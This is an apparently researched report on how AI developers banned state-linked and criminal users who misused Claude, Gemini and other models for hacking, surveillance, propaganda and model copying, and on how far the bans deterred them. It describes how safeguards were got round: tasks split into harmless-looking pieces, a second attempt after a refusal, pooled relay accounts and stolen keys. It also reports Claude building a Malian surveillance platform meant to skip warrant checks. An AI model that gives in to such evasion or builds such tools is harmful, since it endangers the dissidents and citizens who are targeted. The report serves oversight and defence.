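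The group targeted about fifty organisations. It copied student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to collect material from the internet, including from American military and government websites. The material matched the interests of a state intelligence service.

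However, the group concentrated its hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which is odd for a unit that spies on foreign countries. The students may have been working for a state contractor, building a portfolio for job interviews, or both.

The group spent much of its effort looking for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity, but the group kept its working attack code. That code will work without Claude until the manufacturers fix the flaws it exploits.

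### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases don't show how common this kind of misuse is. The largest set of evidence Anthropic has published on it is a study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking.

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's shorter version of the study, describes the selected accounts as "just a subset" of those the company banned in that period, but does not give the total.

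The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflected the threat the user posed, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflected how much the model could help with the requested harm, and the last 30 reflected the harm's actual or potential effects. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts, and Anthropic's classifiers supplied part of the score for effects.

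Most users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the hacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and some low-risk ones. It differed from them in having a framework that linked the steps together with little human input. The number of techniques a hacker uses is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the hacker is, and the researchers want MITRE to add categories for this kind of automation.

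The study found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk hackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk hackers and 100 of the others, so a third of the banned accounts are higher risk. In the second half, it still catches 200 low-risk hackers, but better tools let it catch 255 of the others. The share rises to 56% even though the hackers have not changed.

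The researchers have some evidence of a real shift. Users asked for less help with phishing and more with tasks that only make sense inside a network they had already entered. For example, phishing fell by 8.6%, while attempts to list the user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. But these figures come from the same banned accounts, so they have the same weakness.

The data exclude hackers Anthropic never noticed, who may well include the most careful ones. They also exclude banned users whose activity was too sparse to classify and everyone who used another company's model. The study treats each account as one actor, although one actor, GTG-1002, used several accounts. It does not separate state-linked users from criminals or report how long users had been active before their bans. Its data therefore don't show what proportion of state hackers Anthropic catches, or how quickly.

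The study does show why a developer's monitoring is useful. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) observed in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that hackers still mostly use AI on their own machines, where a victim's security team can't see it. These researchers work for Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection products, but the numbers support their observation. When a hacker uses Claude to write malicious software, Anthropic may be the only outsider able to notice before the attack begins.

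### What the bans achieved

The bans stopped the hackers from using the accounts that Anthropic had found. Anthropic has not reported whether GTG-1002 or GTG-20006 came back. They could have tried new accounts, stolen access keys or another company's model.

Losing Claude probably hurt these groups more than losing ChatGPT hurt the hackers of 2024. GTG-1002 would have needed another capable model or many more people to keep attacking at the same speed. GTG-20006 needed a model to keep rewriting its malware, so without one its existing programs would gradually have become easier to detect.

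But the groups kept everything they had built. Microsoft found that GTG-20006's operators ran their campaign through a control panel that let them manage infected computers and assemble new versions of their main program by choosing options on a form. They could do this without a model. GTG-1002 also kept its framework and could presumably have connected it to a different model. Anthropic now reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of hacker it investigates, and that anyone can download frameworks that do much the same job.

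The bans also did not recover the stolen files or close the hackers' existing ways into victims' systems. GTG-20006 had registered its own devices with some of the organisations it broke into so it could get back in. Only the victims could remove those devices, and they had to know about them first. In such cases, Anthropic's warnings to victims and other companies may have mattered more than the bans. Microsoft, for example, published guidance after its investigation to help travellers and companies protect themselves from the hotel attacks.

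Anthropic has to block the request itself to stop an attack before the theft. Guru and colleagues report that the company's most capable models now have filters that block prohibited hacking requests as they come in. Professionals who do defensive work can apply for permission to make requests that both attackers and defenders might need.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its September report covers, and it says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The finding is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 had been available only since June and hackers who could get what they wanted from Anthropic's less restricted models had little reason to try it.

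## Google's disabled Gemini accounts and users who come back

Google can observe more of a hacking campaign than OpenAI or Anthropic can, because it runs the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hostile actors, draws on both in its reports on AI misuse. But Google publishes much less than OpenAI and Anthropic do about the accounts it closes.

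### What state groups asked Gemini for

In January 2025, Google found that hostile users mainly used Gemini to do familiar work faster. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase, in which hackers were using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. But the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), which covered the last months of 2025, found no state hacking or propaganda group that had made a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

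The table below combines that edition with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Google uses "APT" for an established hacking group and "UNC" for a cluster of activity it has not yet matched to one.

| Group | Country | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Temp.HEX | China | Details about individuals in Pakistan and about separatist organisations |
| APT31 | China | Analysis of security weaknesses and testing plans for specific American targets |
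| UNC795 | China | Help with code and research; a tool for auditing code |
| APT41 | China | Explanations of open-source tools; help fixing and translating code |
| APT27 | China | Software that probably managed a network for hiding where attacks come from |
| APT42 | Iran | Official email addresses; a persona likely to win over a target whose biography it supplied; help with malware |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Job roles and salaries at defence and security companies, for posing as a recruiter |
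| APT45 | North Korea | Analysis of known software flaws and checks on attack code, in thousands of repetitive prompts |

Many of these requests look like ordinary office work, since recruiters also look up salaries and security consultants also ask for testing plans. APT31 took advantage of this by claiming to be a security researcher.

Google also found people from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini for political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. The company had not found any of this material in circulation. Google did not say whether the Saudi users worked for their government, which is a partner of the United States.

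The later editions concentrate on automation. In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) reports Google's September findings that criminals and state groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a growing move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents act autonomously.

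### "Disabling the assets"

In the February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group ended eight case descriptions with the same sentence, saying that Google acted by "disabling the assets associated with this activity". The assets seem to be accounts and the projects through which programmers use Google's models. Google did not say in any of these cases how many assets it disabled, when it did so, or how long the group had been using Gemini by then. It also did not say whether any of the groups returned.

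Google said it had used the cases to strengthen its classifiers and the model, so that Gemini would refuse to help with such attacks. It published no refusal rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes helped. Gemini refused UNC795's attempts to create prohibited tools, but the group still came back several days a week for help with code and research, which suggests that refusals alone are not enough.

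OpenAI and Anthropic also leave out information, but they disclose more than Google does, such as totals of disrupted networks, account counts and admissions that a safeguard failed. Google may be saying little so that hackers don't learn what it can see, which would be a reasonable motive, but this leaves the public with almost no evidence about what its bans achieve.

Google has some evidence of what users did with its model's output, which the other two companies usually lack. It saw a group called UNC6418, which it has not tied to any country, use Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards send phishing messages to all of those accounts. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. No matter when Google disabled the group's access, the group had already got what it needed from Gemini.

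### How state groups replace accounts

In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a system that supplies AI accounts to both state hackers and criminals. Some tools open accounts in bulk, and others hide the signs that one person runs many of them. Relay services combine accounts from several AI companies and send each request through whichever account is available. A ban removes only one account from the pool, so the user may barely notice. Relays also mix many people's traffic, which makes it harder for a developer to tell what any one person is doing.

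Google observed UNC6201, a China-linked group, trying to use a public program that signs up for premium accounts automatically. It also observed UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, using tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

UNC5673 has "notable overlaps" with Temp.HEX, one of the groups whose assets Google had reported disabling in February. Some of the same people may therefore have kept or regained access to Gemini. This does not prove that anyone returned after a ban, because overlapping clusters do not always consist of the same people, and Google did not say whether the pooling began before or after it disabled the Temp.HEX accounts.

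The developers of PROMPTSPY, an Android spying program that uses Gemini to navigate a victim's phone, also planned for losing access. They designed it so they could replace its Gemini API keys remotely, without reinstalling the program. Google disabled the assets it had linked to PROMPTSPY but did not tie the program to a government.

### Rotated, borrowed and stolen accounts

Cases from Anthropic show that an individual needs little to spread work across accounts. One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, ran an automated fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, switching between them to avoid usage limits and detection. The operator's program repeatedly asked Claude for sets of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about a hundred sets, an average of three or four per account.

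The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for them. A state agency could presumably afford far more than 29 accounts. Anthropic did not say whether it had closed any of the accounts before it discovered the operation, so the case doesn't show that bans had failed 28 times.

The Kenyan case is better evidence of a user who came back. OpenAI's tip about a returning user led Anthropic to a Claude account used to write political tweets in batches of 50. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed the opposition was breaking up. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. If the two companies were tracking the same person, as the tip suggests, that person had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban and was also using Anthropic's. Anthropic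 found no government involvement, and the campaign reached no real audience.

People working for three Iranian propaganda institutions got around Anthropic's regional restrictions by registering with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude their locations, employers and jobs. Anthropic identified them from these statements and from official branding in the documents they produced, so more discreet users would have been harder to catch.

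Some users don't need to register an account. A lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. When Anthropic cancels a stolen key, it interrupts the owner's service, and a thief who has more keys can switch to another.

### The copying of Claude

The largest known test of bans involves companies rather than spies. Distillation is a common method of training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's answers, and developers use it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude, mostly through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment details. It gave figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and its answer, and the daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's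 totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | About 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one relay network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | About 860,000 | None given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
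| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. On its busiest day, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. A busy programmer with an AI agent could probably send that many, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same relay services work for several companies.

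Two other companies needed few or no accounts of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company and, in Anthropic's view, used it to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its counts. It said it had attributed the campaigns with high confidence, and it blamed the companies rather than the Chinese government.

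State-linked users also reached Claude through the relays without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about one person and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. These users had no Claude accounts for Anthropic to close, so it could cut them off only by finding the relay.

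Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported attempts to copy Gemini, which it attributed to companies and researchers around the world rather than state groups. In one campaign, somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised this in real time and reduced the risk. Google also uses defences that can make a copied model perform worse. These may discourage copying more than a ban does, because the copier pays for data that turns out to be poor.

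### Making return expensive

A banned user can easily sign up again with a new email address, so developers try to recognise how the user works as well as who the user claims to be. Anthropic built detection around the Bangladeshi operator's habits because it expected the person to open new accounts. To avoid detection, such an operator has to change the program and the routine as well as the name, which might take only an afternoon with a coding model's help. Anthropic also published the format of the operator's output, so other companies can look for it, but the operator can also see what to change.

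Developers can't easily find linked accounts by their behaviour when that behaviour is innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based freelance team that was developing software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. To find accounts like these, a developer has to trace the connections between them. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious relay accounts to an organisation and act against the organisation as a whole, instead of banning the accounts one by one.

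When companies share information about banned users, it is harder for those users to come back, because their easiest move is often to a competitor. Anthropic both shares identifiers and receives tips. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. When hackers pool accounts from three companies, a warning from one helps only if the other two act on it promptly. The companies do not publish how many tips they send or how many lead to a ban.

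Developers can also ask for proof of identity. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale, or an account operating from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the user to verify their identity and ban those who fail. This should stop casual users and make bulk registration more expensive. It is unlikely to stop professional criminals, since one Russian-speaking group had already got automated accounts past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also doesn't stop someone using a stolen API key.

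A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered discounted access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A banned user who buys access on the black market may therefore get a worse model and lose other accounts.

The best evidence that safeguards change behaviour comes from Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to copying the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker.

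### Measuring deterrence

No company has published the data needed to show whether bans deter anyone. A useful record for each banned operator would include the dates of the first known misuse, the ban and any return, the number of linked accounts, and how much the operator used the model before and after the ban. Companies would also need to compare records, because a user who disappears from Gemini may have reappeared on Claude.

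Even a complete set of such records would miss people who returned unnoticed. Suppose a company bans 100 operators and finds 20 of them again within three months. It could estimate how many it missed by hiring testers to return after a ban using real offenders' methods. If its systems caught half of the testers, about 40 of the 100 operators had probably returned. The other 60 might have given up or gone to a competitor, and the companies could tell which only by comparing records.

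Google can watch some groups after they lose access, so it could count APT42's phishing messages in the months before and after it disabled the group's Gemini accounts. A drop that lasted longer than the group's usual quiet periods would suggest that the ban had hurt the group. If the messages continued at the same rate, APT42 had probably found another model or had never needed one.

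## Claude accounts working for China, Iran, the Emirates and Mali

Outsiders can't count the people a security agency is watching the way Google can count a hacking group's phishing messages after a ban, so most of what the public knows about AI in state surveillance comes from the developers. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes ten surveillance cases, most of them tied to China or Iran, and an influence operation that the company links to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

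All of these users had the same type of access, an ordinary account, but the governments involved range from adversaries of the United States to one of its partners. Comparing the cases can therefore show whether politics changed the outcome.

### Police and state security in China

The municipal cyber police unit that monitored public opinion had automated most of its work. Claude Code collected material through a web browser, queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. The wider operation also tracked the account of Teacher Li, the dissident whom ChatGPT users from China had tried to attack.

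A local state security bureau in the same cluster used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and campaign groups abroad. The briefings called major human rights organisations hostile forces and described advocacy for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, as close to terrorism. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this the most serious part of the case because it looks like scouting ahead of an operation. Anthropic did not report whether anyone acted on the information.

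The bureau wrote up its routine in a manual on using AI, which includes a prompt telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst who serves China's national security apparatus. Officials without their Claude accounts can still follow the manual, and most of it would probably work with another capable model.

Claude refused a police academy student's request at first, but on the second attempt it sorted ten private citizens into enforcement categories. One category covered petitioners, people who file grievances with the authorities, whom the police wanted to intercept before they could file. Anthropic published neither version of the request, so outsiders can't tell whether the student disguised its purpose or simply asked again.

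### Replacing a team of analysts

Another group of Chinese users had Claude compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The group's templates had a field for each target's exploitable weaknesses. Anthropic reports that many teams of analysts once did this work, and that a single office with an AI assistant was now producing thousands of investigations a month.

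Another user had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score each for political sensitivity and rewrite it in official language, for example by putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Anthropic judged with medium confidence that this user was a contractor with government clients. Some of the resulting briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out.

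The most elaborate case was an attempt to recruit informants in Syria. The operator wanted reports on Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army, and went about it in several steps:

1. Separate software copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels.
2. Claude turned the messages into profiles in Chinese, picking out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned.
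3. The operator noted which targets still had relatives in Xinjiang, where China's domestic security services could put pressure on them.
4. Claude drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary.

The operator spoke no Arabic and offered people payment for information. Losing Claude in the middle of these conversations probably damaged the operation, since the operator then needed another model or a human interpreter to continue, but the profiles remained. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

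Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the Chinese cases, in which the dissidents, Uyghurs and religious leaders were familiar targets but one person could now watch many more of them.

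### Two Iranian units

The sixteen Iranian accounts belonged to two units that Anthropic linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Anthropic found evidence that the units vetted candidates for government posts and responded to tasks from senior officials.

One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse the connections between accounts in a set of 155,216 tweets and single out 39 accounts belonging to opposition figures and Iranians abroad.

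The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude as its engineering department. Its products included:

- a tool for finding the identity behind a messaging account, and another that did the same for a phone number;
- a fake web page for stealing national identity numbers;
- a program that reported Telegram accounts in bulk;
- a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested the identities of social media users.

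Both units fed their findings into a central system called Arman. A person's file listed their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". The units shared no code or staff, yet each had used Claude to build extensions or interfaces for Arman. Anthropic could close their accounts, but Arman and its records were on Iranian computers.

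### What Claude refused

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against the Chinese police and state security users. The refusals it describes in the Chinese and Iranian cases suggest where those safeguards were weak.

| User | What Claude refused | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Police academy student, China | The first request for a "stability maintenance" report | Named ten people as targets after another prompt |
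| Religious affairs group, China | Nothing reported | Translated sources and wrote dossiers |
| Recruiter of informants in Syria | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiled vulnerable people and wrote recruitment messages |
| Two Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Built surveillance tools and analysed opposition accounts |
| Separate Iranian malware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Helped with many of the same projects in smaller pieces |

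Claude mostly refused when the wording of a request made its purpose clear, as in a request to interrogate somebody covertly. A request to fix a browser extension, however, looks like ordinary programming. The malware developer exploited this by splitting projects into web-development tasks that each seemed harmless, and the safeguards worked less consistently across these smaller sessions.

Profiling and analysis also seem to have been hard to separate in practice. Claude turned down the Iranian units' explicit profiling requests but helped with the analysis used to pick out 39 accounts to monitor, so the distinction made little difference to the people behind those accounts.

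Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the table. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it usually describes refusals without counting them. A surveillance user whom Claude always refused would have produced little to report. The cases do show that a determined security agency could get useful work out of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the models these users had. They did not have Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards.

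### The Emirates and the UN Human Rights Council

Anthropic acted against the user working for the Emirates, a US partner and a major buyer of American AI infrastructure, because of what the user was doing. It did not cite its regional restrictions.

One operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot", which ran on the operator's private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, the operator used the same instruction file to direct Claude to work towards dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The operator also ran and paid for about 300 fake influencer accounts. A front group copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that came from the state. Other files profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists.

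Part of the operation concerned Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. NDTV's *Detected UAE-Linked Campaign To Influence Sudan Conflict Narratives*, an AFP story, reports that the Emirates have repeatedly been accused of supporting the paramilitaries, which they deny. The operator compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who investigate human rights, after they criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

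The operator also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions ensured that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. The session's debate on the UN investigation in Sudan took place on 15 June, according to Human Rights Watch's statement to the Council, *Sudan* (2026). Eleven days earlier, accounts on X had posted near-identical graphics blaming Sudan's branch of the Brotherhood for instability in the region.

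The Emirates could already speak openly at the Council. According to Sharjah 24's *UAE refutes false claims to conflict in Sudan at UNHRC* (2026), an Emirati diplomat used his country's right of reply in February to reject accusations from one of the warring parties. The ghost-written speeches would have come from people who appeared to be independent Sudanese witnesses rather than government representatives.

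Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the ghost-written testimony was delivered. In its list of general trends, it refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the Emirati case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. The second version is safer to rely on because it comes from the detailed account and states what Anthropic could not confirm. If somebody did deliver the speeches, closing the account would not have removed them from the Council's proceedings.

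### A partner government loses an account

Anthropic linked the operation to Emirati government officials with high confidence. The instructions listed senior officials as the intended recipients, and the operator had prepared several documents for direct delivery to them. A contractor hoping to impress a government might write similar instructions and documents, so this evidence alone would not prove that officials ordered the operation. Anthropic may have had more evidence, but it did not publish the officials' names or anything else that would let outsiders check the link.

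The targets fit an older pattern. Africtelegraph's *Anthropic démantèle une opération d'influence liée aux Émirats* (2026) recalls the "Abu Dhabi Secrets" investigation of 2023, in which journalists used documents leaked from the Swiss firm Alp Services to describe files on more than a thousand people and 400 organisations in Europe. If that account is right, Emirati interests were able to pay for such files before Claude existed and could do so again after losing access to it.

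The Emirates did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. Thestival's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, also carried no Emirati reply. It quoted European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told journalists that AI providers should put their house in order and keep their advanced models under control. He criticised the developers, although the Emirati operator had compiled files on members of the European Parliament. Neither report carried a response from the US government.

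Anthropic had a financial reason to be cautious about accusing the Emirates. Three months before the disclosure, Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, reported that Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX had bought into Anthropic in two funding rounds. The stake is thought to be small, and Anthropic declined to comment. Biddle accused the company of a double standard for warning about authoritarian governments while taking money from one. The September disclosure weakens that criticism somewhat, because Anthropic publicly accused Emirati officials despite the investment.

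The case shows that a developer can ban a partner government's operator who uses an ordinary account. Anthropic did not need the Emirates' consent or Washington's permission. It was a small step, since Anthropic closed the operator's access and built detection for related activity but announced no restrictions on other Emirati customers. A developer might find it harder to act against a ministry with a large contract or an investor with a bigger stake.

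### A vendor with unnamed customers

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which public sources suggest is an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The user was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf.

Claude received posts in batches of about 25 and estimated each author's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for every finding. The platform then produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government documents, with suggested counter-arguments and a separate mood score for each Gulf nationality.

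The user also had Claude write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics, in Persian, Arabic, English and German. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts and thought the vendor was stockpiling them for later use. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure that it found in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, followed by phishing and attacks on people's devices. Convincing posts would have helped such accounts win people's trust.

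Anthropic caught this work at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. It thought the customers were probably Arabic-speaking and in the Gulf, but did not name any. Banning a vendor can affect several governments without the developer knowing who they are, but those governments can still hire another vendor.

### Lakana 360

In Mali, Anthropic acted after the state intelligence service had received the surveillance platform that a Claude subscriber built for it. The subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer for the platform, Lakana 360. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic says in one place that the platform monitors those cards and in another that it can surveil the networks. Anthropic saw the design work but not the finished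 system in operation, so the 25 million figure is better evidence of what the consultant built than of how many people the agency watches.

The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and infer that people are meeting secretly. It can also place individuals on watch lists tied to particular areas and match them against the national biometric registry. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

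The consultant designed the platform to get around a Malian law that requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. Claude was instructed to produce dossiers without asking officers for legal authorisation. The consultant dropped the warrant check from that component, leaving it off by default, and the platform stored the data indefinitely. A human engineer might have objected or told a journalist, but Anthropic does not report that Claude refused any of the work.

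The consequences could be severe. The US State Department and human rights researchers have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* (2026), which covered the case for readers in the region, included no reply from the Malian authorities.

Anthropic banned the consultant and built detection tools to prevent further misuse. The ban did not affect the finished platform, which the agency runs locally. Anthropic can't withdraw code that Claude has written or disable another company's model on a Malian computer.

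The S2T and Malian cases differ mainly in how far the work had gone when Anthropic found it. Anthropic didn't publish how long the consultant had used Claude, so it is unclear whether it could realistically have banned the consultant sooner. An earlier ban might have left the agency with an unfinished platform, though the consultant could still have switched to another coding model.

Other users prepared to work without Claude. A weapons-building group in northern Yemen had made an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned its accounts. A Chinese military researcher developing software for suppressing air defences had connected the program to a model on an internal network. Klein told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

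Mali's platform will still need maintenance as phone networks change and software breaks, and the agency may want new features, so losing Claude could slow the consultant's future work. But the agency can keep using the version it has, and Anthropic can't find out what the agency does with it.

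## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Anthropic could close the Emirati operator's account without putting a government contract at risk. Microsoft had more to lose in 2025, when journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The customer was Israel's defence ministry, which had bought from Microsoft for years, and Israel was at war in Gaza. That September, Microsoft disabled some services the unit used but continued to supply the ministry with others.

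Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence, meaning intercepted calls and messages, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. The journalists reported that the unit had a separate area of Azure, but the servers belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore switch services off, which Anthropic could not do with the Malian platform. Microsoft found it much harder to learn what the unit used the services for.

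### The first review

In early 2025, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *Leaked documents show ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* that dozens of army units had bought Azure services. He drew on commercial records from the defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The military had relied heavily on cloud and AI services from Microsoft and its partner OpenAI since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Microsoft employees had worked alongside some units to help them adopt these services.

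The public figures on this AI use are poor. Campaigners cite a 64-fold rise, which appears in a resignation letter that a Microsoft data-centre technician in Italy sent to thousands of colleagues in June 2026. Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email* cautions that the figure has not been independently confirmed. Without a starting level, it also reveals little about volume, since going from 10 requests a day to 640 and going from 10,000 to 640,000 are both 64-fold rises. The figure covers AI use in general, so it does not show how much of the work OpenAI's models did.

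OpenAI could not have handled this customer the way it handles ChatGPT users, because Microsoft hosted the models and held the account.

Microsoft (2025) responded to the reports on 15 May with the results of a review conducted partly by the company and partly by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, the Associated Press reported (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

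Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the ministry's work on a government cloud that other companies provide. Neither limit explains what the reviewers missed, because the recordings were stored on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres.

### The recordings in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

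The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep the calls of millions. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit worked together daily to build the separate area of Azure. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel.

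The figure of 200 million hours is the size of the data expressed as hours of audio, not a count of recordings. Other army units also bought storage from Microsoft, and the journalists could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Sources also said officers in the West Bank used it to prepare arrests and sometimes searched it for a reason to detain someone they had already decided to arrest. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that the military transcribed and translated the intercepts, then checked them against its in-house targeting systems. Several sources told +972 Magazine that the project had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

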